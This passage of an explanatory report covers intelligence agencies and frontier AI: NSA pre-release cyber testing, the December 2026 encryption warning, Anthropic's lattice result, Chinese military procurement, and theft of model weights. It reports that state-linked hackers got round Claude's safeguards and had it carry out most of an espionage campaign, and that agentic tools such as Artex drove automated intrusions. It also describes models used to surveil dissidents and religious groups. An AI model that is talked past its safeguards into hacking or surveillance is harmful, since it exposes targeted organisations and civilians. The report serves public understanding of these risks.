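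On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. In a letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the officials to let the centre keep working and to allow publication "to the extent possible". De Mooy also writes that the administration "reportedly" gave this instruction. Neither cites a written instruction, so their accounts add little independent confirmation.

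If the report is true, the public loses CAISI's findings on Chinese models as well as a few papers about American ones. Those findings gave businesses a reason to avoid a risky Chinese model and let anyone check official claims about how far ahead the United States was. An intelligence service can brief the president on such comparisons, but a hospital choosing software can use them only if the service releases its findings.

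### How well can the NSA judge a model?

The order gives the American government a good chance of knowing what its companies' models can do in hacking. The NSA can compare a model with its expert hackers and set tasks that no public laboratory could, based on real military networks or foreign defences. Its testers could measure whether a model avoids detection, which the British ranges barely test. Early access would let them do this before a rival service has had time to copy or steal the model.

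That knowledge is limited because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model could pass without anyone examining whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or would escape its operators' control. A month is also short, and models often do better once people have learned how to use them, so if the NSA tests a model only once, before release, the result may soon understate what users can do with it.

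The NSA also has a conflict of interest that a civilian tester would not have, because the same test that shows a model is dangerous shows that it would be useful for spying. If the NSA found that a model was excellent at hacking, it could advise caution about releasing it and still want to use it for its own operations. The agency therefore has a reason to test carefully, but also to favour a slow release that prolongs its advantage. Outsiders could not easily tell which motive had shaped its advice.

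Secret results are also harder to correct. AISI disclosed the set-up mistake in its Zero Energy tests, so readers could discount the result somewhat. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark might lead the NSA to label a model wrongly or miss a dangerous one, and few people outside the agency would be able to notice.

Some of this can change without publishing any tests. De Mooy proposes yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. She also proposes giving developers written reasons and a way to appeal. She wants published criteria for trusted partners, since about 100 organisations had privileged access by August and nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that research centres with security clearances, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent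 assessors. These centres already work for the Defense Department and take no money from the developers. The federation accepts that this would add time and expense. Because the window is only 30 days, the assessors would have to work alongside the NSA, not after it.

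## The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that frontier companies had told the government about weaknesses in encryption that people use today. The agency makes and breaks codes and hacks computers, and for decades its only serious competitors were other governments. It did not say whether it had already known about the weaknesses. If it had not known about them, private companies have overtaken it in its own field.

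### How encryption depends on hard problems

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the oldest kind, the sender and receiver share one secret key, which they must agree on beforehand. In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to scramble a message and keeps a second key that unscrambles it. This allows a browser to set up a secure connection with a bank's website that it has never contacted before.

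RSA is the best-known public-key system. The receiver multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product N together with another number, e. The sender turns the message into a number m and sends

c = m^e mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The receiver gets the message back by calculating c^d mod N. The number d is easy to work out for anyone who knows p and q. Take p = 3 and q = 11, so that N = 33, with e = 3 and d = 7. The message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31, and 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4 again. Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11, but in practice N often has more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a way to split such a number on an ordinary computer in a useful time.

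Nobody has proved that there is no fast way to factor the large numbers used in RSA. People trust RSA because mathematicians have looked for one for half a century and failed. A machine that is very good at mathematics could therefore threaten encryption without breaking into any computer system. However, Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that a discovery about the underlying problem may leave real systems safe. A new method can be faster in theory and still take far too long on any key that people use.

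*Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) explains that a large quantum computer could break both RSA and the elliptic-curve systems that have replaced it in many places. Such a computer would calculate using the physics of very small particles, but nobody has built one large enough to do this. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses problems that researchers believe would be hard for quantum computers too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, including ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which show that a message or program really comes from its stated source.

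The change is urgent even without a quantum computer because intelligence services record encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls this practice "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". If a diplomatic cable has to stay secret for 25 years, encryption that will fail in 20 years is already too weak for it.

### A "significant threat" that is not "immediate and widespread"

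The NSA said the companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The agency told operators of national security systems, which include military command networks and systems that hold classified information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

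In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies had consulted the companies and concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

Both descriptions can be true. The agencies ruled out a threat that is both immediate and widespread, but a threat could still be immediate for a few systems or reach many systems in some years' time. The NSA was also addressing a different audience, people who may need to keep secrets for decades, while the joint statement was also meant for banks, hospitals and the public.

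The government has not disclosed which companies made the discoveries, which systems they affect or how the methods work. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) adds that the NSA did not say whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a result on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, but would not say whose.

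*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's technical guidance tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. For systems that cannot yet change, it suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key. It leaves the lattice standards unchanged. This advice would be consistent with a discovery that weakens the smaller keys of older systems. But the NSA did not claim in the guidance that anyone had broken or weakened the methods it wants removed. It had never approved those methods for national security systems, so it may simply have been enforcing old rules more firmly.

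Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called the warning "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they agreed with the government that businesses should adopt the new algorithms quickly. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publicly supported the government's push.

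That push had begun before the warning. In June President Trump ordered agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031. On 1 October the NSA announced further measures, and NSA's *News & Highlights* identifies quantum computing as the threat behind them. Two months later the agency cited AI discoveries as well. It had probably learned something in those two months that it took seriously, although an agency that wants its contractors to move faster would also have a motive to cite a new threat.

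### Anthropic's lattice result

Anthropic's published result is the one piece of this story that outsiders can check. A lattice is a regular grid of points, which for encryption has hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a lattice problem called learning with errors. Someone chooses secret numbers s₁ to sₙ and publishes many equations of the form

a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + error = b (mod q)

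The numbers a, b and q are public, while each error is small and secret. Without the errors, school algebra would quickly reveal the secret numbers. But each step of adding and subtracting equations also combines the errors, until they are large enough to hide the answer.

The standards use equations with a repeating algebraic pattern, called a structured lattice, because the pattern makes the system more efficient. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the most practical attacks ignore this pattern and treat structured lattices as no easier to break than ordinary ones. Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found an attack that exploits the pattern but needs a quantum computer.

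Anthropic shared its findings on 16 November with members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, and published them on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's approximate running time as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is a measure of how many blocks there are, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this grows much more slowly with n than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. But a cost that grows slowly can start out enormous. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²):

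| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 steps | 2^2,880 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 steps | 2^3,920 steps |

The new attack is faster only in the last row. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix n at 256 and get their stronger versions by raising k, which also increases the computation the new attack needs.

CIRG calls the amount of computation the attack would really need "galactic". Even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. Anthropic agrees that its method is much slower than existing attacks at the sizes people use. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the company says the work lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three other papers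 in the release raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

CIRG lists 21 members, from universities such as Stanford and MIT and from companies such as IBM. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design both standards and has an interest in their continued use. But Ryan, who works for the security firm Trail of Bits, came to the same conclusion and advised users of the standards to do nothing for now. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will ever threaten real keys. CIRG recommends continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort.

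The proof could also turn out to be wrong. In 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen claimed to have found a quantum attack on lattice-based cryptography, but reviewers soon found a fatal mistake in its ninth step (Schneier on Security, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, 2024). Nobody can test such an attack by running it, because the quantum computer it needs does not exist.

CIRG also distinguishes Anthropic's result from recent attacks that use a mathematical result from OpenAI against structured lattices. Those attacks run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. Neither line of work explains the NSA's warning well. If the agency had been alarmed about lattices, it would hardly have told military networks to move quickly to standards that depend on them. That supports the official's statement that the warning was about something else.

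The lattice result shows that a company's models can do original research in the NSA's field, even if it never threatens a real key. In July, Anthropic had already disclosed that it used Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system. The NSA has published no comparable record of its recent codebreaking research, so outsiders cannot compare its work with that of the models.

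### Secret discoveries of the 1970s

At least twice, intelligence services have been years ahead of public researchers in cryptography without outsiders knowing it. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, who had just joined the agency, found one in November 1973 that was essentially the same as RSA. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976, and the three academics RSA is named after made their system public in 1977. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, when it released Ellis's account, *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*.

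The other case is differential cryptanalysis, an attack on ciphers in which both sides share one key. The attacker gets many pairs of messages encrypted, each pair differing in a chosen way, and studies how the differences spread through the cipher. Some patterns appear more often than chance would predict, and they reveal parts of the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented the technique publicly in 1990. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that his team had known about it by 1974. IBM had designed DES, which became the US government's standard cipher, to resist the attack. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept the reasons for its design secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

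| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead | Secret revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 (GCHQ) | November 1976 | Almost 7 years | 1997 |
| The method now called RSA | November 1973 (GCHQ) | 1977 | Just under 4 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 (IBM and the NSA) | 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |

GCHQ invented public-key cryptography before academics did but kept it secret until 1997. All the public evidence in 1980 would have led an observer to conclude that GCHQ had missed it. Anyone who now infers from the NSA's silence that companies are ahead could be making the same mistake.

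The cases also show that discovering something first may bring little practical advantage. GCHQ did not turn its discovery into a widely used system, while academics and companies built much of the internet's security on their own discoveries. In the DES case, a private company shared the secret with the agency and kept it for national security reasons. Similarly, frontier companies have now told the government about discoveries that the public cannot see.

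But the 1970s are a weak guide to how large a lead the NSA might have today. Few academics worked on cryptography then, and now thousands do. We also know of only a few leads, all of which governments or companies eventually revealed. Agencies may have had others that remain secret, and public researchers may have made some discoveries before the agencies did, without any agency admitting it.

### What the warning shows about the NSA

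If the government's account is accurate, the companies can at least find weaknesses in working encryption that the NSA considers serious. The warning does not establish how much the NSA knew beforehand. The agency may have learned of the weaknesses from the companies, known all of them already, or known only part of the mathematics.

The NSA can gain from keeping an encryption weakness secret, as it can with a software flaw, and an encryption weakness might also let it decrypt years of recorded traffic. A software company can often patch a bug within days, but replacing an encryption algorithm worldwide takes many years, so the secret can stay valuable for longer than an ordinary zero-day.

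The secret loses value once a company finds the same flaw, because a rival service may soon find or steal it too. The NSA would then want American networks to change quickly, even if it had used the flaw for years. It would issue much the same warning whether or not the discovery was new to it.

A short calculation shows how little the warning reveals. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the NSA knew and that it did not. The observer also estimates that the agency would issue such a warning 90 per cent of the time if the discovery was new to it and 80 per cent of the time if it already knew. After the warning, the probability that the discovery was new is

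0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53 per cent

The observer's estimate has changed by three percentage points. Someone who thinks the NSA would almost never warn about a flaw it was using would change their estimate much more, but the agency's past behaviour doesn't clearly support that view. With DES, the NSA kept an attack secret but still let IBM protect the American standard against it.

The NSA's rules for its own side's networks are slightly better evidence, because it has to rely on them itself. It had not approved the methods that it now wants removed for use on these networks. That could mean it secretly knew of a weakness in them, or only that it was cautious. The NSA does require ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in their largest versions, for the same networks. Doing so would be reckless if it knew of a practical attack on them, so its codebreakers have probably not found one.

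Private disclosure adds to the NSA's existing conflict of interest as a tester of companies' models. The agency can use what the companies told it against foreign networks until those networks' owners change their encryption, though there is no public evidence that it is doing so.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The method itself would be the most useful evidence, because once it is public, cryptographers can check whether the NSA's earlier choices protect against it unusually well. A similar check worked for DES. Biham and Shamir found that DES resisted their attack far better than similar ciphers did, which suggested that its designers had known about the technique, and Coppersmith confirmed this years later. The NSA probably knew about the new weakness if its older designs avoid it in a way that ordinary caution cannot explain, and probably did not if it relied on a vulnerable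 system for its own secrets until the companies came forward.

Hours before Anthropic published its papers, two Democratic members of the House asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI, CISA, NIST and ODNI on whether advanced models might break encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. They could also ask when the NSA first learned of each weakness and have it show dated records. Congress could then find out sooner, though the answer might never reach the public.

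Companies can make their side of the comparison clearer by publishing what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort each attempt took, as CIRG has asked them to do. A model that finds a flaw in a day, on a problem that specialists had studied for 20 years, is stronger evidence of ability than one that succeeds after months of work with expert help. The NSA's side may not be fully known until its files are declassified. In GCHQ's case, that happened 24 years after Cocks's discovery.

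## China and other rivals: what their services are known to use

American officials point first to China when they explain why their services must keep up in AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave its public view of China's aims in its annual threat assessment of March 2026, but revealed little about the AI that Chinese spies use.

The assessment's section on AI has one paragraph on China and does not mention any Chinese intelligence service. The agencies wrote that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and is promoting the use of AI at home and abroad, drawing on its large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and growing foreign partnerships. In a separate section on hacking, which does not mention AI, they called China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to American government, company and infrastructure networks.

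The agencies were more specific a year earlier, when they thought the Chinese army probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and enable attack networks, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. The new assessment has almost nothing on AI and disinformation, Defense One points out.

*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026) gives one example of hackers using AI, an extortion operation in August 2025 against governments, health services and religious institutions. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, named no state when she described it to senators, but Defense One attributes the operation to China. Her example resembles a large extortion scheme that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) disclosed, also in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about Chinese services.

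### How Chinese services get models

The Chinese army publishes many of its purchasing notices so that suppliers can bid, and these notices are the best public evidence of what it wants to buy. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on thousands of AI-related notices from the past three years. They found requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies.

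In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model that could translate, pick out key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Much of this is intelligence analysts' work, and it overlaps with what the CIA's deputy director has promised his own analysts. Another unit, in Anhui province, asked in March 2025 for a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack". A third notice was for a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack". CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* also lists requests for face and gait recognition, deepfakes, and surveillance tools that recover deleted data.

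Anyone can copy DeepSeek's open-weight models, so an army unit can install one on a closed network without asking the company. DeepSeek therefore can't restrict military use by refusing contract terms, as Anthropic could with the Pentagon. Open weights also save time. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the Anhui unit published its request two months later.

Units still need contractors to build the systems around a model. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement notices from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company that is allowed to work on classified projects and builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips.

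Private firms are less dominant in Chinese military AI as a whole than in work involving DeepSeek. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing army ties took eleven of the top fifteen places. Private firms may be more prominent in DeepSeek work because its tools were newer and they adapted to them faster. The army also spread its contracts widely, with 1,222 of the 1,560 winners receiving only one.

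Some Chinese military researchers have doubts about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau report that experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy found that one of DeepSeek's models sometimes gave unstable or risky answers, such as over-aggressive target assignments. Others worried about data leaks and hostile manipulation of open-source software. Chinese police have run trials in which DeepSeek analyses surveillance video, but they mostly use it for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

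Chinese services can also demand help under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law matters more for what a service cannot simply download, such as a model still in testing, users' conversations or engineers' expertise. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump's testing programme leaves developers free to withhold an unreleased model from the NSA. The text of the Chinese law does not show how often services use it on AI companies, or what happens when a company resists.

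None of these procurement studies covers the Ministry of State Security. The ministry could download the same models as the army, and probably does, but that is an inference. Even for the army, a notice shows only that a unit wanted a system, not that the system arrived or worked. The army also presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases off a public website. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not support comprehensive claims about how far the army has adopted AI.

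### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models use different measures. Futurism quotes a figure from Stanford's AI Index, and Axios reports a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

| Who made the estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research institute | Open-weight models with the best models of any kind, on general ability | About 4 months behind |
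| Britain's AISI, July 2026 | The best open-weight models with the best of any kind, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months behind |
| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | The top Chinese model with the top American one | 2.7 per cent behind |
| Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | About level, at a fifth of the running cost |

The estimates from Epoch AI and AISI include open-weight models from any country, but Chinese companies make many of the best ones. Stanford's percentage cannot be converted into months. For the 2025 edition, Stanford used ratings from a website now called Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. If the new figure is also based on these ratings, 2.7 per cent is about 40 rating points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small difference in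 conversation, and it is weak evidence of whether a model can break into a network.

AISI's hacking figure is the most relevant to an intelligence service. Time horizons are doubling every four months, so a model that is four to seven months behind has 50 to 30 per cent of the newest model's horizon. After a nine-month security assessment, even an American model would give the CIA only 21 per cent. A Chinese service that installed a Chinese model on its release day could therefore have a better model than the CIA, even though China was behind. Nobody outside China knows how quickly its services install new models.

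All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they cannot rule out Alex Stamos's suggestion that China keeps excellent models private. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and a Chinese company could do the same with its best model while sharing it with the state.

It is much less likely that the Chinese state has secretly trained a better model from scratch. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, companies rather than the government develop China's most capable models. The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress also credited progress on language models to the commercial and academic sectors, according to DefenseScoop.

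A secret programme would also need a lot of compute, which is scarce in China. In May 2025 an army laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, whose export the United States restricts, to work with models of 32 and 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the larger model fits on two of these chips. Sixteen are enough to run and adapt such models, but training a frontier model takes many thousands. Another army unit asked for access to older Nvidia chips through a computing supplier.

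These requests do not rule out a large secret data centre, but it would have to compete for chips with Chinese companies that are also short of them. The Decoder reports that CSET researchers think the United States still has an advantage in computing power, but that slow procurement and conflicts with companies such as Anthropic are weakening its position. Futurism puts last year's private investment in AI at $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but these figures leave out Chinese state money. China is also working to reduce the shortage. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that China's approach covers everything from chips and computing infrastructure upwards.

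A more plausible secret model is a company's next one, given to the state early and without safeguards. This would narrow the gap by the number of months the company held the model back, but American companies also have unreleased models, and these could offset the gain.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Chinese hackers have also used American models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to break into organisations abroad. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), the company noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated it for ten days. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards and directed it at about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

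Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in cyberattacks by Chinese hackers, while people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that as many as four intrusions succeeded and that some yielded sensitive information. Anthropic said the hackers had not breached any part of the US government, but would not say whether they had tried.

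If people's time is what limits a hacking team, handing 80 per cent of the work to a model lets the team attack up to five times as many targets, and handing over 90 per cent lets it attack up to ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, and people had to catch these errors. People also still made the most important decisions, and the percentages measure the amount of work Claude did, not the skill involved.

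Outsiders could not check much of this. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that no independent agency had confirmed the Chinese government's involvement. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the government was involved, based partly on the digital infrastructure the hackers used. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusation "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the group and which agencies the hackers had attacked. Accounts also differ on basic facts. An Associated Press report, published by The Independent as *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*, calls the campaign modest in scope and refers to 30 individuals, while other outlets refer to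 organisations.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the announcement, because it argued that the same abilities make Claude valuable to defenders. But the announcement was embarrassing, since it showed that a foreign state's hackers had beaten the company's safeguards. The central claim is probably right, although neither the attribution nor the 80 to 90 per cent figure has independent support.

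Chinese spies took a risk by using Claude, because an American company could watch them and close their accounts. The simplest explanation for their choice is that Claude was better at the job than any model they could run themselves. They may also have found it more convenient, or expected to finish before anyone noticed. If they chose it for its quality, their access to American models mattered as much as the quality of Chinese ones, and American companies' lead of a few months did little to protect the United States.

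### What Anthropic saw its users do

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One closely resembles an intelligence service's daily work. A China-based user in defence intelligence had Claude research foreign microwave weapons, identify their components and trace the suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*. The user also drafted restricted briefings for senior Communist Party, military or state security officials. This is the closest publicly known Chinese counterpart to the CIA's AI-generated report.

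Another user had links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. This user built software for modelling attacks on air defences and changed a simulation to include 12 targets in Taiwan. A third user produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system for the Chinese navy. China's foreign ministry said that it was not aware of Anthropic's report and that it opposed smears against the country.

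Much of the spying targeted civilians. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* lists Catholic cardinals, Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan Buddhists and the Falun Gong religious movement among the targets of users in China. In Iran, two linked units with 16 Claude accounts claimed to have watched or profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. They analysed 155,216 tweets to identify 39 opposition accounts, about 4,000 for each account. A few officers could hardly read that many tweets closely, but a model can. The US Intelligence Community had predicted in its 2024 assessment that governments would use generative AI for repression across borders, according to Defense One.

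Some of these services were using Claude to replace programmers as well as analysts. The Standard's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) reports that a contractor for Mali's security authorities had Claude design the authorities' intelligence-gathering software. Anthropic concluded that AI was standing in "for an engineering workforce". Unit 8200 needed reservists from Google and Meta to build its language model, but a service that only wants a surveillance database can now have a commercial chatbot do much of the engineering.

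Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. They also show only what people did with Claude. A service that runs DeepSeek on its own computers does not appear in any company's records, so the report probably misses the most careful users. The cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models except one case of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. This is mildly reassuring about the limits on Mythos, but Fable was on public sale for only about two months of the period the report covers.

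### The suspected breach of the CIA and the FBI

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using AI to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, and the Chinese embassy said that China opposes hacking. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* says it is unclear how far the hackers got. "Sensitive" does not necessarily mean classified, and neither article says that the hackers reached a classified network.

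President Trump came close to confirming the story. "We spy on China, they spy on us," he said, adding that he thought the Americans did it better. But he may only have been repeating news reports.

The hackers reportedly used Artex, a program that directs AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. A Chinese engineer released it for free in July 2026, saying it was for testing networks with the owner's permission. In October, after attackers had misused it, the engineer withdrew it and denied any part in the attacks, but copies kept circulating.

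Artex has no AI model of its own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, it can work with Claude, OpenAI's models or Chinese ones. The FBI found that the attacker-controlled copies it examined mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed this to the models' abilities, relatively low cost and lack of observable safeguards.

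Criminals also use Artex, so its use in an attack does not by itself point to the Chinese state. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and that most of the attacks involved the program. But security companies have linked other Artex campaigns to China. CrowdStrike said that a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used the program against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine of them. Microsoft blamed a different group aligned with China for an attack on a software supplier's customers.

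CISA had warned on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents involving tools of this kind, some at federal civilian agencies. It gave no number and did not name the agencies, so the warning is consistent with the newspaper's account but does not confirm it. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes CISA as saying that the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but do not change their methods or the flaws they look for.

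Vapor Panda's known success rate was about 1 in 22. Such odds might deter a team that had to attack each organisation by hand, but they matter less when software carries out the attacks. If cheap Chinese models were enough for these attacks, an intelligence service does not need the best model to get into badly maintained networks. The British results on Zero Energy suggest that it may still need one for strongly defended networks. The FBI found that Artex produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which is a drawback for spies because it may alert defenders.

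### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Clayton's list of competitors also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the documented cases show people in these countries using existing models rather than training their own frontier models. Google said in November 2025 that hackers linked to the Russian government had used an AI model in an attack on Ukraine, Mint reports. Anthropic's Russian cases included software for attack drones, but the company thought the developers were probably freelancers. The best-documented use in Iran is surveillance by the two units with Claude accounts. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude in a fraudulent employment scheme. The March 2026 assessment describes such schemes, in which North Koreans take computing jobs at foreign companies under false identities, as a way around strong security, but it does not mention AI in that passage.

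## Stealing and copying models from American companies

The Chinese hackers who used Claude in 2025 worked through accounts that Anthropic could monitor and close, but a spy who copied Claude's weights could run the model for years without the company knowing.

A company spends billions of dollars on data centres, specialists and experiments to train a frontier model, but the finished product is a file. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive and would transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* points out that a thief avoids most of the cost of development and can run the model without the company's safeguards.

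Running a stolen model still takes chips. China's chip shortage would hold back a company that wanted to serve millions of customers with one, but an intelligence service with a few hundred hackers needs far fewer chips. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the hardest British test network cost $168.

A rival's strength depends partly on how well American companies guard their models. A state that is six months behind catches up on the day it steals the newest weights. It then falls behind again as the companies train better models, unless it can steal those too or learn how the companies made them.

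### What a spy can take

Training methods stay useful longer than any one set of weights because a rival can apply them to its next model. Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of the company's confidential AI material while secretly setting up his own business in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, described the case to the House Intelligence Committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He also noted that staff at AI companies travel, publish and change jobs, so methods can leave a company without spying.

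Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, requires only accounts, and the weights never leave the company. A spy can also listen to a company's leaders or read their documents. A rival can learn from these which research is working, what the company will release next and whom to recruit, although the plans alone do not give it the model's abilities.

### Five levels of security

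The American research institute RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights, from simple trickery to a military takeover. It estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance. RAND defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last.

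| Level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for this level and estimates that a company could introduce them in six to twelve months. RAND wrote in 2024 that some of the measures needed for the highest level were not yet feasible.

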